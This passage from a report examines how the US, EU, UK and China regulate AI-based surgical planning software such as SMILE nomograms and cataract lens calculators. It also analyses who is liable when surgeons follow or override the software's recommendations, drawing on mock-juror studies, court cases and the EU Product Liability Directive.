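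FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the January revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes this large. Surgeons and patients therefore had no formal opportunity to object.

The day after the 6 January revision, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The 29 January version still lists a document with the same title among the agency's existing policies and links to the international regulators' forum that wrote it. A maker could reasonably be unsure how much weight the document now carries.

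### Updating a model within agreed limits

A maker normally has to submit a new application to the FDA before making a significant change to a device. This rule suits an implant better than a model that needs retraining when the lasers or the patient population change. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the maker can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

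A plan has three parts. The maker describes the intended changes, sets out how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For a SMILE model, a plan could look like this:

- **Change:** retrain twice a year on new three-month results, with the same inputs, laser and range of prescriptions.
- **Test:** compare the old and new versions on 1,000 eyes that neither has seen, with separate results for strong prescriptions and high astigmatism.
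- **Limit:** release the new version only if its typical error is no larger in any group and it has no more errors above 1.00 D.
- **Risk:** a faulty measuring machine at one clinic could distort the new training data, so check each clinic's data separately first.

Adding far-sighted patients would go beyond this plan and require a new application. So would changing the software from advising the surgeon to setting the laser automatically.

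The plan makes some updates faster, but a hospital may receive a new version that no regulator has examined individually. The test of 1,000 eyes is only just large enough to detect a doubling of large errors from 1% to 2%, and in a subgroup of 50, it could detect only a much bigger change. Hospitals therefore still need to check each new version themselves.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. If the maker specifies a change in advance and documents it in the first assessment, the change does not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment.

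### Europe: a device first, then a high-risk AI system

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, the second-lowest class. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that drives or influences another device takes that device's class. A SMILE nomogram program would probably be class IIb, because surgical lasers generally are and a bad setting can lead to a second operation. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in class IIa or above before they are sold, even if surgeons can review the output.

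The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI-based medical devices that need a notified body. A stand-alone planning program qualifies as a device in its own right, and AI built into a laser qualifies if it is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed that term, and its preamble excludes AI that only assists users or optimises performance. The definition still includes any component whose failure endangers health. A nomogram that doubled a correction would endanger health, even if a laser maker said that it merely optimises performance.

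Some nomogram software may fall outside the AI Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude some long-established methods, including linear regression. VISULYZE produced a one-line regression in Chengdu, so its maker might argue that the software is not AI under the Act, although it could still be a medical device.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to makers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with safeguards that match the risk. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

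- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Because surgeons must be able to disregard an output, software cannot send its own setting to a laser without giving the surgeon a way to change it. This requirement also limits how far a designer can go in preventing mistakes. For example, removing the manual entry box that the surgeon used in the English wrong-eye case would also remove a way to override a bad recommendation.

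The wording on automation bias is weaker. Makers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, but the article sets no test of whether overseers catch wrong recommendations. A maker might try to comply by providing a paragraph in the manual and a training video. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, since planted errors misled even the doctors who had taken an AI course.

Article 26 applies to deployers, meaning those who use the system professionally. The deployer is usually the hospital, but a surgeon who runs a private clinic is also one. Deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employed surgeon expected to oversee the software would lack this authority if they needed a manager's permission to override it.

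Deployers must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. If they control the input data, they must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, which in laser surgery is long enough to match a setting with its three-month result but far too short to detect a rise in rare large errors.

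### Which European dates apply

Both articles were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The new regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed this to 2 August 2028. It sets an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for other high-risk uses, such as recruitment.

If the first copy of a model is on the EU market before the duties begin, the maker can keep selling it without meeting them, and users of the model are exempt too. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include software for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

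This grace period gives makers a reason not to improve an old model that needs it. For software that learns from past cases, it will matter a great deal whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

The European Union also told the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where device law already gives equivalent protection. In those cases, the Commission can limit several of the AI Act's duties on makers, including those in Article 14, but not the duties on deployers in Article 26. Device law requires makers to reduce errors in use but has no express rule on automation bias, so the Commission would have difficulty showing that device law fully replaces Article 14.

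Two other provisions affect hospitals sooner. Hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the 2026 changes make clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. The changes also let hospitals use sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, to look for bias when this is strictly necessary and they apply strict safeguards. Hospitals don't have to do this, whereas the US rule described earlier requires many hospitals to look for discrimination.

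The dates could still matter much less for surgical software. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that a separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into device law during the 2026 negotiations, but the member states' position prevailed and both sets of rules remained. The trade association now sees the revision of device law as the main chance to change this.

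The TÜV association, which represents German testing and certification companies, opposes removing medical devices from the AI Act (TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026)). Some of its members assess medical devices, so it has a commercial interest, as the device makers do. Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote on the revision in December. The member states must also agree before the revision becomes law.

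### The United Kingdom and China

Great Britain still regulates medical software under rules from 2002, based on older EU law. Much stand-alone software falls into their lowest risk class, so its maker can certify it without an outside assessment. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a commission in September 2025 to advise on a new framework, which it planned to publish in 2026 (MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*).

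The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who respond to such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure does not represent clinicians or the public.

The final report, published on 10 September 2026, recommends a staged rollout and continuous monitoring for new AI tools, and suggests stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA (MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026)). Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares the first stage to learner drivers' plates. A regulator could first allow a SMILE model to be used on ordinary eyes, then add very short-sighted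 ones after seeing results, much like the hospital plan in the previous section.

Henrietta Hughes, the commission's deputy chair, said patients want to know when clinicians use AI, want it to support clinicians instead of replacing them, and want clear accountability. The commission is only advisory, as HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) notes, so its report does not itself change the law. HSSIB succeeded the body that investigated the wrong-eye lens.

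China, where many of the studies described earlier took place, first considers how mature the algorithm is. Under its regulator's 2021 classification principles, AI software that helps clinicians decide on treatment, such as treatment-planning software, belongs in class III, the highest, if its safety and effectiveness are not yet well established. Software that only processes data or takes measurements belongs in class II. A new laser-planning program could therefore face China's strictest review while a similar calculator was exempt in the US.

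### Is the clinician's review enough protection?

The case for the US exemption is that surgeons have always used rules that no regulator approved. Anyone can publish a nomogram in a journal without the FDA's permission, and the same calculation is no more dangerous on a web page. Strict review could delay corrections to a rule that clinics need to update often. The exemption also encourages makers to be open, because they have to explain their software to qualify.

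Critics can object that the law lets makers sell software without first proving to a regulator that it works, and leaves surgeons to find its faults. The legal test is whether the maker intends surgeons to be able to review the basis of a recommendation, not how often they succeed. The FDA recognises that urgency makes automation bias worse, but the intensive-care doctors in the simulation failed to stop 17% of the dangerous recommendations even without time pressure.

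The protection depends on the type of error. Surgeons can catch a reversed minus sign or a recommendation that differs from their own by a full dioptre, provided they have an independent measurement and have worked out their own setting. They cannot tell from one patient that a program undercorrects everyone by 0.20 D. If results ordinarily vary between eyes by 0.35 D, a clinic would need results from about 24 eyes to have an 80% chance of detecting that undercorrection. Finding out whether large errors have become twice as common would take hundreds more. Only tests on many patients can reveal these faults, and a maker is better placed to run them before sale than each clinic is afterwards.

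The exemption can also discourage better software. A detailed corneal scan seems to make lens predictions more accurate for cataract patients who have had laser surgery, but adding one to an exempt calculator would make the calculator a regulated device in the US. Some makers may leave out the scan to avoid the cost of regulation, even if patients would benefit.

A compromise would keep the exemption but require evidence that the review works. The FDA already notes that some developers may need to run usability tests. It could expect makers to plant errors in practice cases and report how many of them surgeons catch and how many good recommendations they reject. The simulation needed only 38 doctors, so even a small company could afford a similar study. Such a study would not reveal a consistent error of 0.20 D, so the maker would still have to publish results from a large group of patients.

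Surgeons have had limited influence on these choices. *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) quotes a *JAMA* article that found that surgeons' involvement in governing surgical AI is "scattered" and that many surgical societies have no permanent contact with regulators. Developers and hospital administrators, by contrast, are always present.

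## Who is liable when a followed or overridden recommendation harms a patient?

A surgeon is liable in negligence if a reasonably careful surgeon would not have made the same choice and that choice harmed the patient. Neither a wrong lens power nor a disagreement with the software proves negligence. The hospital can also be liable for choosing or running the software badly, and the maker for selling a defective product. No court seems to have ruled on a surgeon who followed or overrode a recommended setting, so lawyers can only predict the outcome from general principles.

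### Cause, blame and liability

Suppose a cataract patient had laser surgery for short sight 15 years ago. The eye needs a 22.0 D lens, but a standard formula overestimates the power of the flattened cornea and gives 19.0 D. If each dioptre of lens power changes the prescription by about 0.7 D, the 19.0 D lens leaves the patient about 2.1 D far-sighted and in need of glasses or another operation.

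Several people may have caused that result. The maker left out a field for earlier surgery, the technician did not ask about it, and the surgeon accepted the number. Each is a cause if the patient would have received the right lens had that person acted differently. Moral blame is narrower because it depends on what each person knew and could control.

Legal liability determines who must compensate the patient, and it does not always follow blame. A hospital usually has to pay for an employed surgeon's negligence even if its managers did everything right. A surgeon who accepts a recommendation without reading it deserves some blame, but owes the patient no compensation if the lens turns out to be right.

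To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to prove that the surgeon owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes this framework as common to the United States and Germany. In the US, a lay jury usually weighs the evidence of experts hired by each side. German judges rely more on an independent, court-appointed expert.

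### One lens, four cases

If the software has no field for earlier laser surgery and recommends 19.0 D, a surgeon who accepts it has followed wrong advice. A court would ask whether a careful cataract surgeon would have noticed the error. One probably would have if the notes mention the laser surgery, because the problem is well known. The SAGES white paper on liability (November 2025) takes the same approach. Surgeons can be negligent for "blindly" following a flawed recommendation that a prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong, and courts have already held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software. The surgeon's best defence would be that the notes did not mention the laser surgery, the patient denied any earlier surgery and the measurements looked normal.

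The patient also has to prove that more care would have changed the result. If the surgeon carelessly skipped a second calculation, but the clinic's only other formula would also have given about 19.0 D, the omission did not cause the harm. An expert can check this by rerunning the formula if someone kept the measurements.

A surgeon who rejects the 19.0 D recommendation and implants the 22.0 D lens has prevented the harm. Overriding wrong advice is likely to lead to a claim only if the replacement is wrong too. For example, the surgeon may realise that 19.0 D is too weak, implant a 25.0 D lens on a guess and leave the eye about 2.1 D short-sighted. A court would look at how the surgeon chose 25.0 D and whether a suitable formula was available. Spotting the software's mistake would not excuse the guess, and the software's maker could argue that the surgeon had not relied on its recommendation.

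Now suppose the software does prompt for earlier surgery and recommends 22.0 D. The surgeon follows this sound advice, but the lens settles in an unexpected position and the eye finishes 1.00 D short-sighted. With hindsight, a lens of about 20.5 D would have been better, but a court should judge the choice by what the surgeon could have known before the operation. Even with the better methods described earlier, only about six in ten eyes with earlier surgery finish within 0.50 D of target. The surgeon would need to show that the inputs were correct and that the patient knew about this risk.

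The surgeon is hardest to defend if they rejected the sound recommendation of 22.0 D and implanted the 19.0 D lens that their usual formula gave. In *When Intuition Meets the Algorithm*, a medico-legal analysis of AI in orthopaedics, Basile, Bolcato and colleagues (2026) warn that surgeons may have to justify rejecting a recommendation even if they do not fully understand how the software reached it. Habit would be a weak justification here, because surgeons know that the usual formula fails in these eyes. But if a repeat measurement had contradicted the first and the surgeon had recorded this before operating, an expert might well support the decision.

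### How the standard of care moves

American courts traditionally judged whether doctors were careful by comparing their conduct with customary practice, but some now ask what a reasonable physician would do (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*).

Under either test, a new tool is riskier to follow at first. If nearly every surgeon uses a written formula and the software recommends a lens 3 D away from the formula's result, the patient's expert can testify that other surgeons would not have implanted that lens. Once most surgeons use the software, the expert can criticize a surgeon who ignored it on the same ground. While surgeons are still switching, a surgeon with a good reason could probably defend either choice.

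Courts can also require more care than is customary in the profession. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye specialists negligent for not testing the eye pressure of a patient under 40, although the profession did not routinely test people that young. The court stressed that the test was simple and harmless. Few courts elsewhere have gone so far, but the same reasoning would apply much more readily to a quick second calculation before a lens implant than to an expensive planning robot.

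The standard of care should change only as evidence for a new method builds up. Special formulas for eyes with earlier laser surgery are well established, so using the ordinary formula on these eyes gives a surgeon little protection against liability. There is much less evidence for data-driven SMILE settings, so an expert would struggle to argue that a careful surgeon had to abandon a sound nomogram for them.

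Basile and colleagues expect surgeons to need stronger reasons to override a recommendation once researchers have validated the software externally. They add that software can replace a general impression of "high" or "low" risk with a documented figure. For instance, a surgeon who operates despite a high predicted risk of infection may later have to show what precautions they took.

### What mock jurors thought

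Tobia and colleagues tested how potential jurors judge doctors who use AI. In March 2020, they gave American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer and analysed 1,356 responses. In the story, an AI system recommended either the usual dose of a drug or one five times as large, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

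Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. They also recruited 248 German doctors, because medical experts have great influence in German courts. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning that participants judged the decision more reasonable.

| Dose the doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
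|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, as the AI recommended | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual, as the AI recommended | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Usual, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, but its confidence intervals show which figure is right.

The Americans surveyed in 2020 scored a doctor 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whether it was the usual dose or the unusual one. Giving the usual dose added 0.68 points, so the AI's support had the larger effect. Tacconelli and colleagues say they replicated this result. They found the same pattern in 2023, but the AI's support added only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier effect. The surveys excluded different shares of participants, which may explain some of the drop.

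These results suggest that following the written rule does not reliably protect a doctor who rejects unusual advice. In 2020, Americans rated that choice slightly worse than accepting the advice, and in 2023 they rated the two about the same. Tacconelli and colleagues also conclude that German doctors viewed the two choices as equivalent. That conclusion is stronger than the data support, because the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.12 points in favour of rejecting the advice to 0.67 points in favour of accepting it.

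The participants gave ratings, not verdicts, and did so without hearing opposing experts or deliberating. Nearly all the ratings were above the midpoint of the scale. The story also in effect covers only two of the four cases, those in which the doctor followed a wrong AI recommendation or overrode a correct one.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed without using AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. If participants learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong, the 50% share fell to a third.

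A follow-up by the same group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether it matters when the radiologist reads the scan. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. This gives surgeons another reason to record their own setting before they see the recommendation. However, the study cannot separate the effect of the order from that of the extra read, and jurors may judge the choice of a lens power differently from a missed bleed.

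A surgeon should not choose a setting based on how jurors would judge it, because legal risk also depends on how often patients are harmed. Suppose 4 in 100 patients have a serious error when the surgeon follows the software, and 8 in 100 do when the surgeon overrides it. If all of those patients sued, and jurors blamed the surgeon in 60% of cases where the software was followed but 40% where it was overridden, the surgeon would lose 2.4 claims per 100 patients by following the software and 3.2 by overriding it.

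### What real courts have decided

SAGES says formal legal precedent is scarce. Basile and colleagues found no relevant decisions in orthopaedics, but they searched Medline, a medical database, rather than court records.

The closest American cases involve surgical navigation systems. Two patients are suing over TruDi, the sinus-surgery system described earlier, and one alleges that Acclarent set a target of only 80% accuracy for some of its new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system, according to the Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News.

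Before filing a lawsuit, one patient asked to question an Acclarent representative about the AI. A Texas appeals court refused her request in June 2024 because she had not shown that her need outweighed the burden on the company (Bishop, in *AI Litigation Update*). The court did not address who was at fault. In February 2026, the parties to a federal suit in Fort Worth were still arguing over evidence, according to Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026). Mealey's *Miss. Federal Judge Trims Claims Against Surgical Robot Maker But Allows Amendment* (2026) reports that a judge in Mississippi dismissed part of a similar claim in July but let the patient revise it.

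Most malpractice claims settle privately, so the lack of rulings does not mean that patients have no complaints. Lawsuits have also followed new medical technologies more quickly over time. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites figures from one Illinois county, where the first suit came more than 10 years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT and four years after MRI.

### What the hospital owes

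A hospital can be liable for its own failures as well as its employees' negligence. Liability for its own failures matters most when the surgeon is not an employee, as is common in the US. SAGES argues that hospitals must vet software before adopting it, check that it suits their patients, monitor it, install updates and withdraw it if it performs badly.

In the lens example, a hospital that treats many former laser patients could be negligent for buying a calculator that cannot record their history. A hospital that ignored a control-chart alarm for months would also be hard to defend.

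According to Basile and colleagues, an Italian law of September 2025 requires organisations to train professionals who use AI, and can make senior managers responsible if a failure to do so harms someone. SAGES goes further and proposes that surgeons obtain a certificate for each AI tool. A surgeon who used a tool without a certificate and didn't tell the patient could then breach the rules on consent, even if they operated competently. A certificate would be easy to check, but nobody has shown that certified surgeons catch more errors.

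Hospitals often sign contracts with the maker that limit the maker's liability or require one side to cover the other's losses. These terms can determine whether the hospital or the maker ultimately pays, but they generally do not prevent a patient from suing either one.

In two studies described by the University of Cambridge, people were more likely to hold a hospital responsible and consider legal action if an adverse event involved AI as well as a doctor. The effect was smaller if the doctor had actively worked with the AI instead of simply relying on it.

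### What the maker owes

An American patient can claim that a maker designed its software badly, tested it inadequately or failed to warn of a limitation. In the lens example, the missing history field would support a design claim, and a manual that did not mention earlier laser surgery would support a failure-to-warn claim. Makers of medical products can usually meet the duty to warn by informing the doctor. A warning in the manual may therefore protect the maker more than the patient, because it strengthens the case against a surgeon who missed it.

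*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, reported in 2020 that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. Federal approval can be a further obstacle in the US, where the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's most rigorous approval process blocks most state-law claims that a device should have been safer. Lasers for correcting eyesight go through that process. A patient harmed by an approved nomogram built into a laser may therefore find it harder to sue than one harmed by a web calculator that no regulator reviewed.

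The European Union is making such claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. The directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or runs online. Patients have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but they do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Several provisions would help the patient in the lens example:

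- Courts must consider foreseeable use. Cataract patients who once had laser surgery are common, so the missing field could be a defect. The preamble adds that a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe.
- If the patient presents a plausible claim, the court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker does not comply, the court must presume a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The maker can then try to disprove it.
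- The surgeon's failure to catch the error does not reduce what the maker owes the patient, although the maker may be able to recover some of the money from the surgeon or hospital.
- The maker remains liable for defects caused by its own updates, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

The directive does not make every inaccurate recommendation a defect. If no available method could do better in such eyes, a single inaccurate recommendation would be weak evidence of a defect. Makers can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. Software already on the market generally stays under the 1985 directive, and lawyers dispute whether that directive covers stand-alone software.

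The directive does not count information as a product, so a nomogram printed in a journal is not one, but a calculator based on it could be. The directive also counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, so a clinic that builds a nomogram with ChatGPT could face a product liability claim as well as a negligence claim.

### How much should rest on the surgeon?

Many surgeons accept final responsibility. SAGES cites interviews in which surgeons described themselves as the "captain of the ship". This view has clear advantages. The surgeon has examined the patient and can refuse the recommendation, the patient knows whom to hold to account, and a surgeon who expects to answer for the setting has a strong reason to check it.

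The objection is that surgeons are blamed for systems they cannot inspect. They cannot examine a secret formula or spot a small, consistent error from one patient's result. Liability may also discourage them from disagreeing with the software. Grayson Baird, a researcher in the radiology experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." If surgeons respond by agreeing more often, patients lose some of the protection that oversight is supposed to provide.

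Holding each party responsible for what it controls answers much of this objection. The surgeon would be responsible for a reversed sign or an overlooked history, the hospital for a neglected alarm, and the maker for biased training data or a missing field. SAGES gives the example of an accident that requires five such failures, two by the developer, two by the hospital and one by the surgeon. Professionals are divided, however. In a survey of European radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

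Investigators traced the failure to its source in both the Toronto kidney model and English wrong-eye lens cases described earlier. Basile and colleagues doubt that anyone has enough control over AI to take full responsibility, and consider its errors very hard to trace to a developer, which seems too pessimistic for surgical settings.

Tests with planted errors could also help courts decide what to expect of a surgeon. Missing an error looks careless if nine in ten comparable surgeons notice it under realistic conditions. If only two in ten do, a court should hesitate to call the others negligent and should look harder at the system's design.

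Some patients will be harmed even though nobody was careless and the product was not defective. Basile and colleagues suggest exploring no-fault compensation, which New Zealand already provides for many treatment injuries. It would spare these patients a lawsuit they would probably lose. But software makers would have less reason to improve their products if they paid nothing towards the compensation.

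### What to tell patients and what to record

SAGES advises surgeons to explain to patients what the AI does, its particular risks, the alternatives, and how the surgeon checks and can override it, and to disclose their training with the tool. Basile and colleagues warn that a surgeon who does not mention the software may breach the duty to inform, partly because the patient loses the chance to seek a second opinion. The spinal surgeon Ehsan Jazini told Congdon that he shows patients examples and discusses the benefits and risks before robotic surgery.

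A full account of every calculation would be excessive, since surgeons have used regression formulas for decades without explaining them to patients. Most patients will care more about how well the method works in people like them. For the cataract patient, the surgeon could cover the main points in a minute or two:

- Software suggests the lens power, and the surgeon checks it with a second method.
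- Earlier laser surgery makes the prediction less reliable, and about four in ten similar eyes miss the target by more than 0.50 D.
- If the result is poor, the options include glasses, laser treatment or a new lens.

Surgeons should also tell patients about any financial tie to the maker. According to the Reuters report, the surgeon in both disputed TruDi operations received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent between 2014 and 2024. The payments do not show that anything improper happened, but a patient might reasonably want to know about them.

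Basile and colleagues recommend keeping the software's recommendations in the patient's record, along with the reasons for any departure from them. For a surgical setting, a useful record would contain:

- the measurements, when and how staff took them, and the software version
- the setting the surgeon chose before seeing the recommendation
- the recommendation and any warnings on the screen
- the final setting and the reason for any large departure
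- what the surgeon told the patient
- the result after healing

Such a record helps an injured patient find out what went wrong. It can also protect the surgeon, because a reason written before the operation is much more convincing than one remembered after a bad result. It will sometimes count against them by showing that they overrode good advice without a reason. Leaving the record blank is also risky, since the software may keep its own log.

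Hospitals should keep these records for much longer than the six-month minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for automatic logs. Under the new Product Liability Directive, patients generally have three years to bring a claim after they learn of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. The maker can usually be held liable for 10 years after placing the product on the market, or up to 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.
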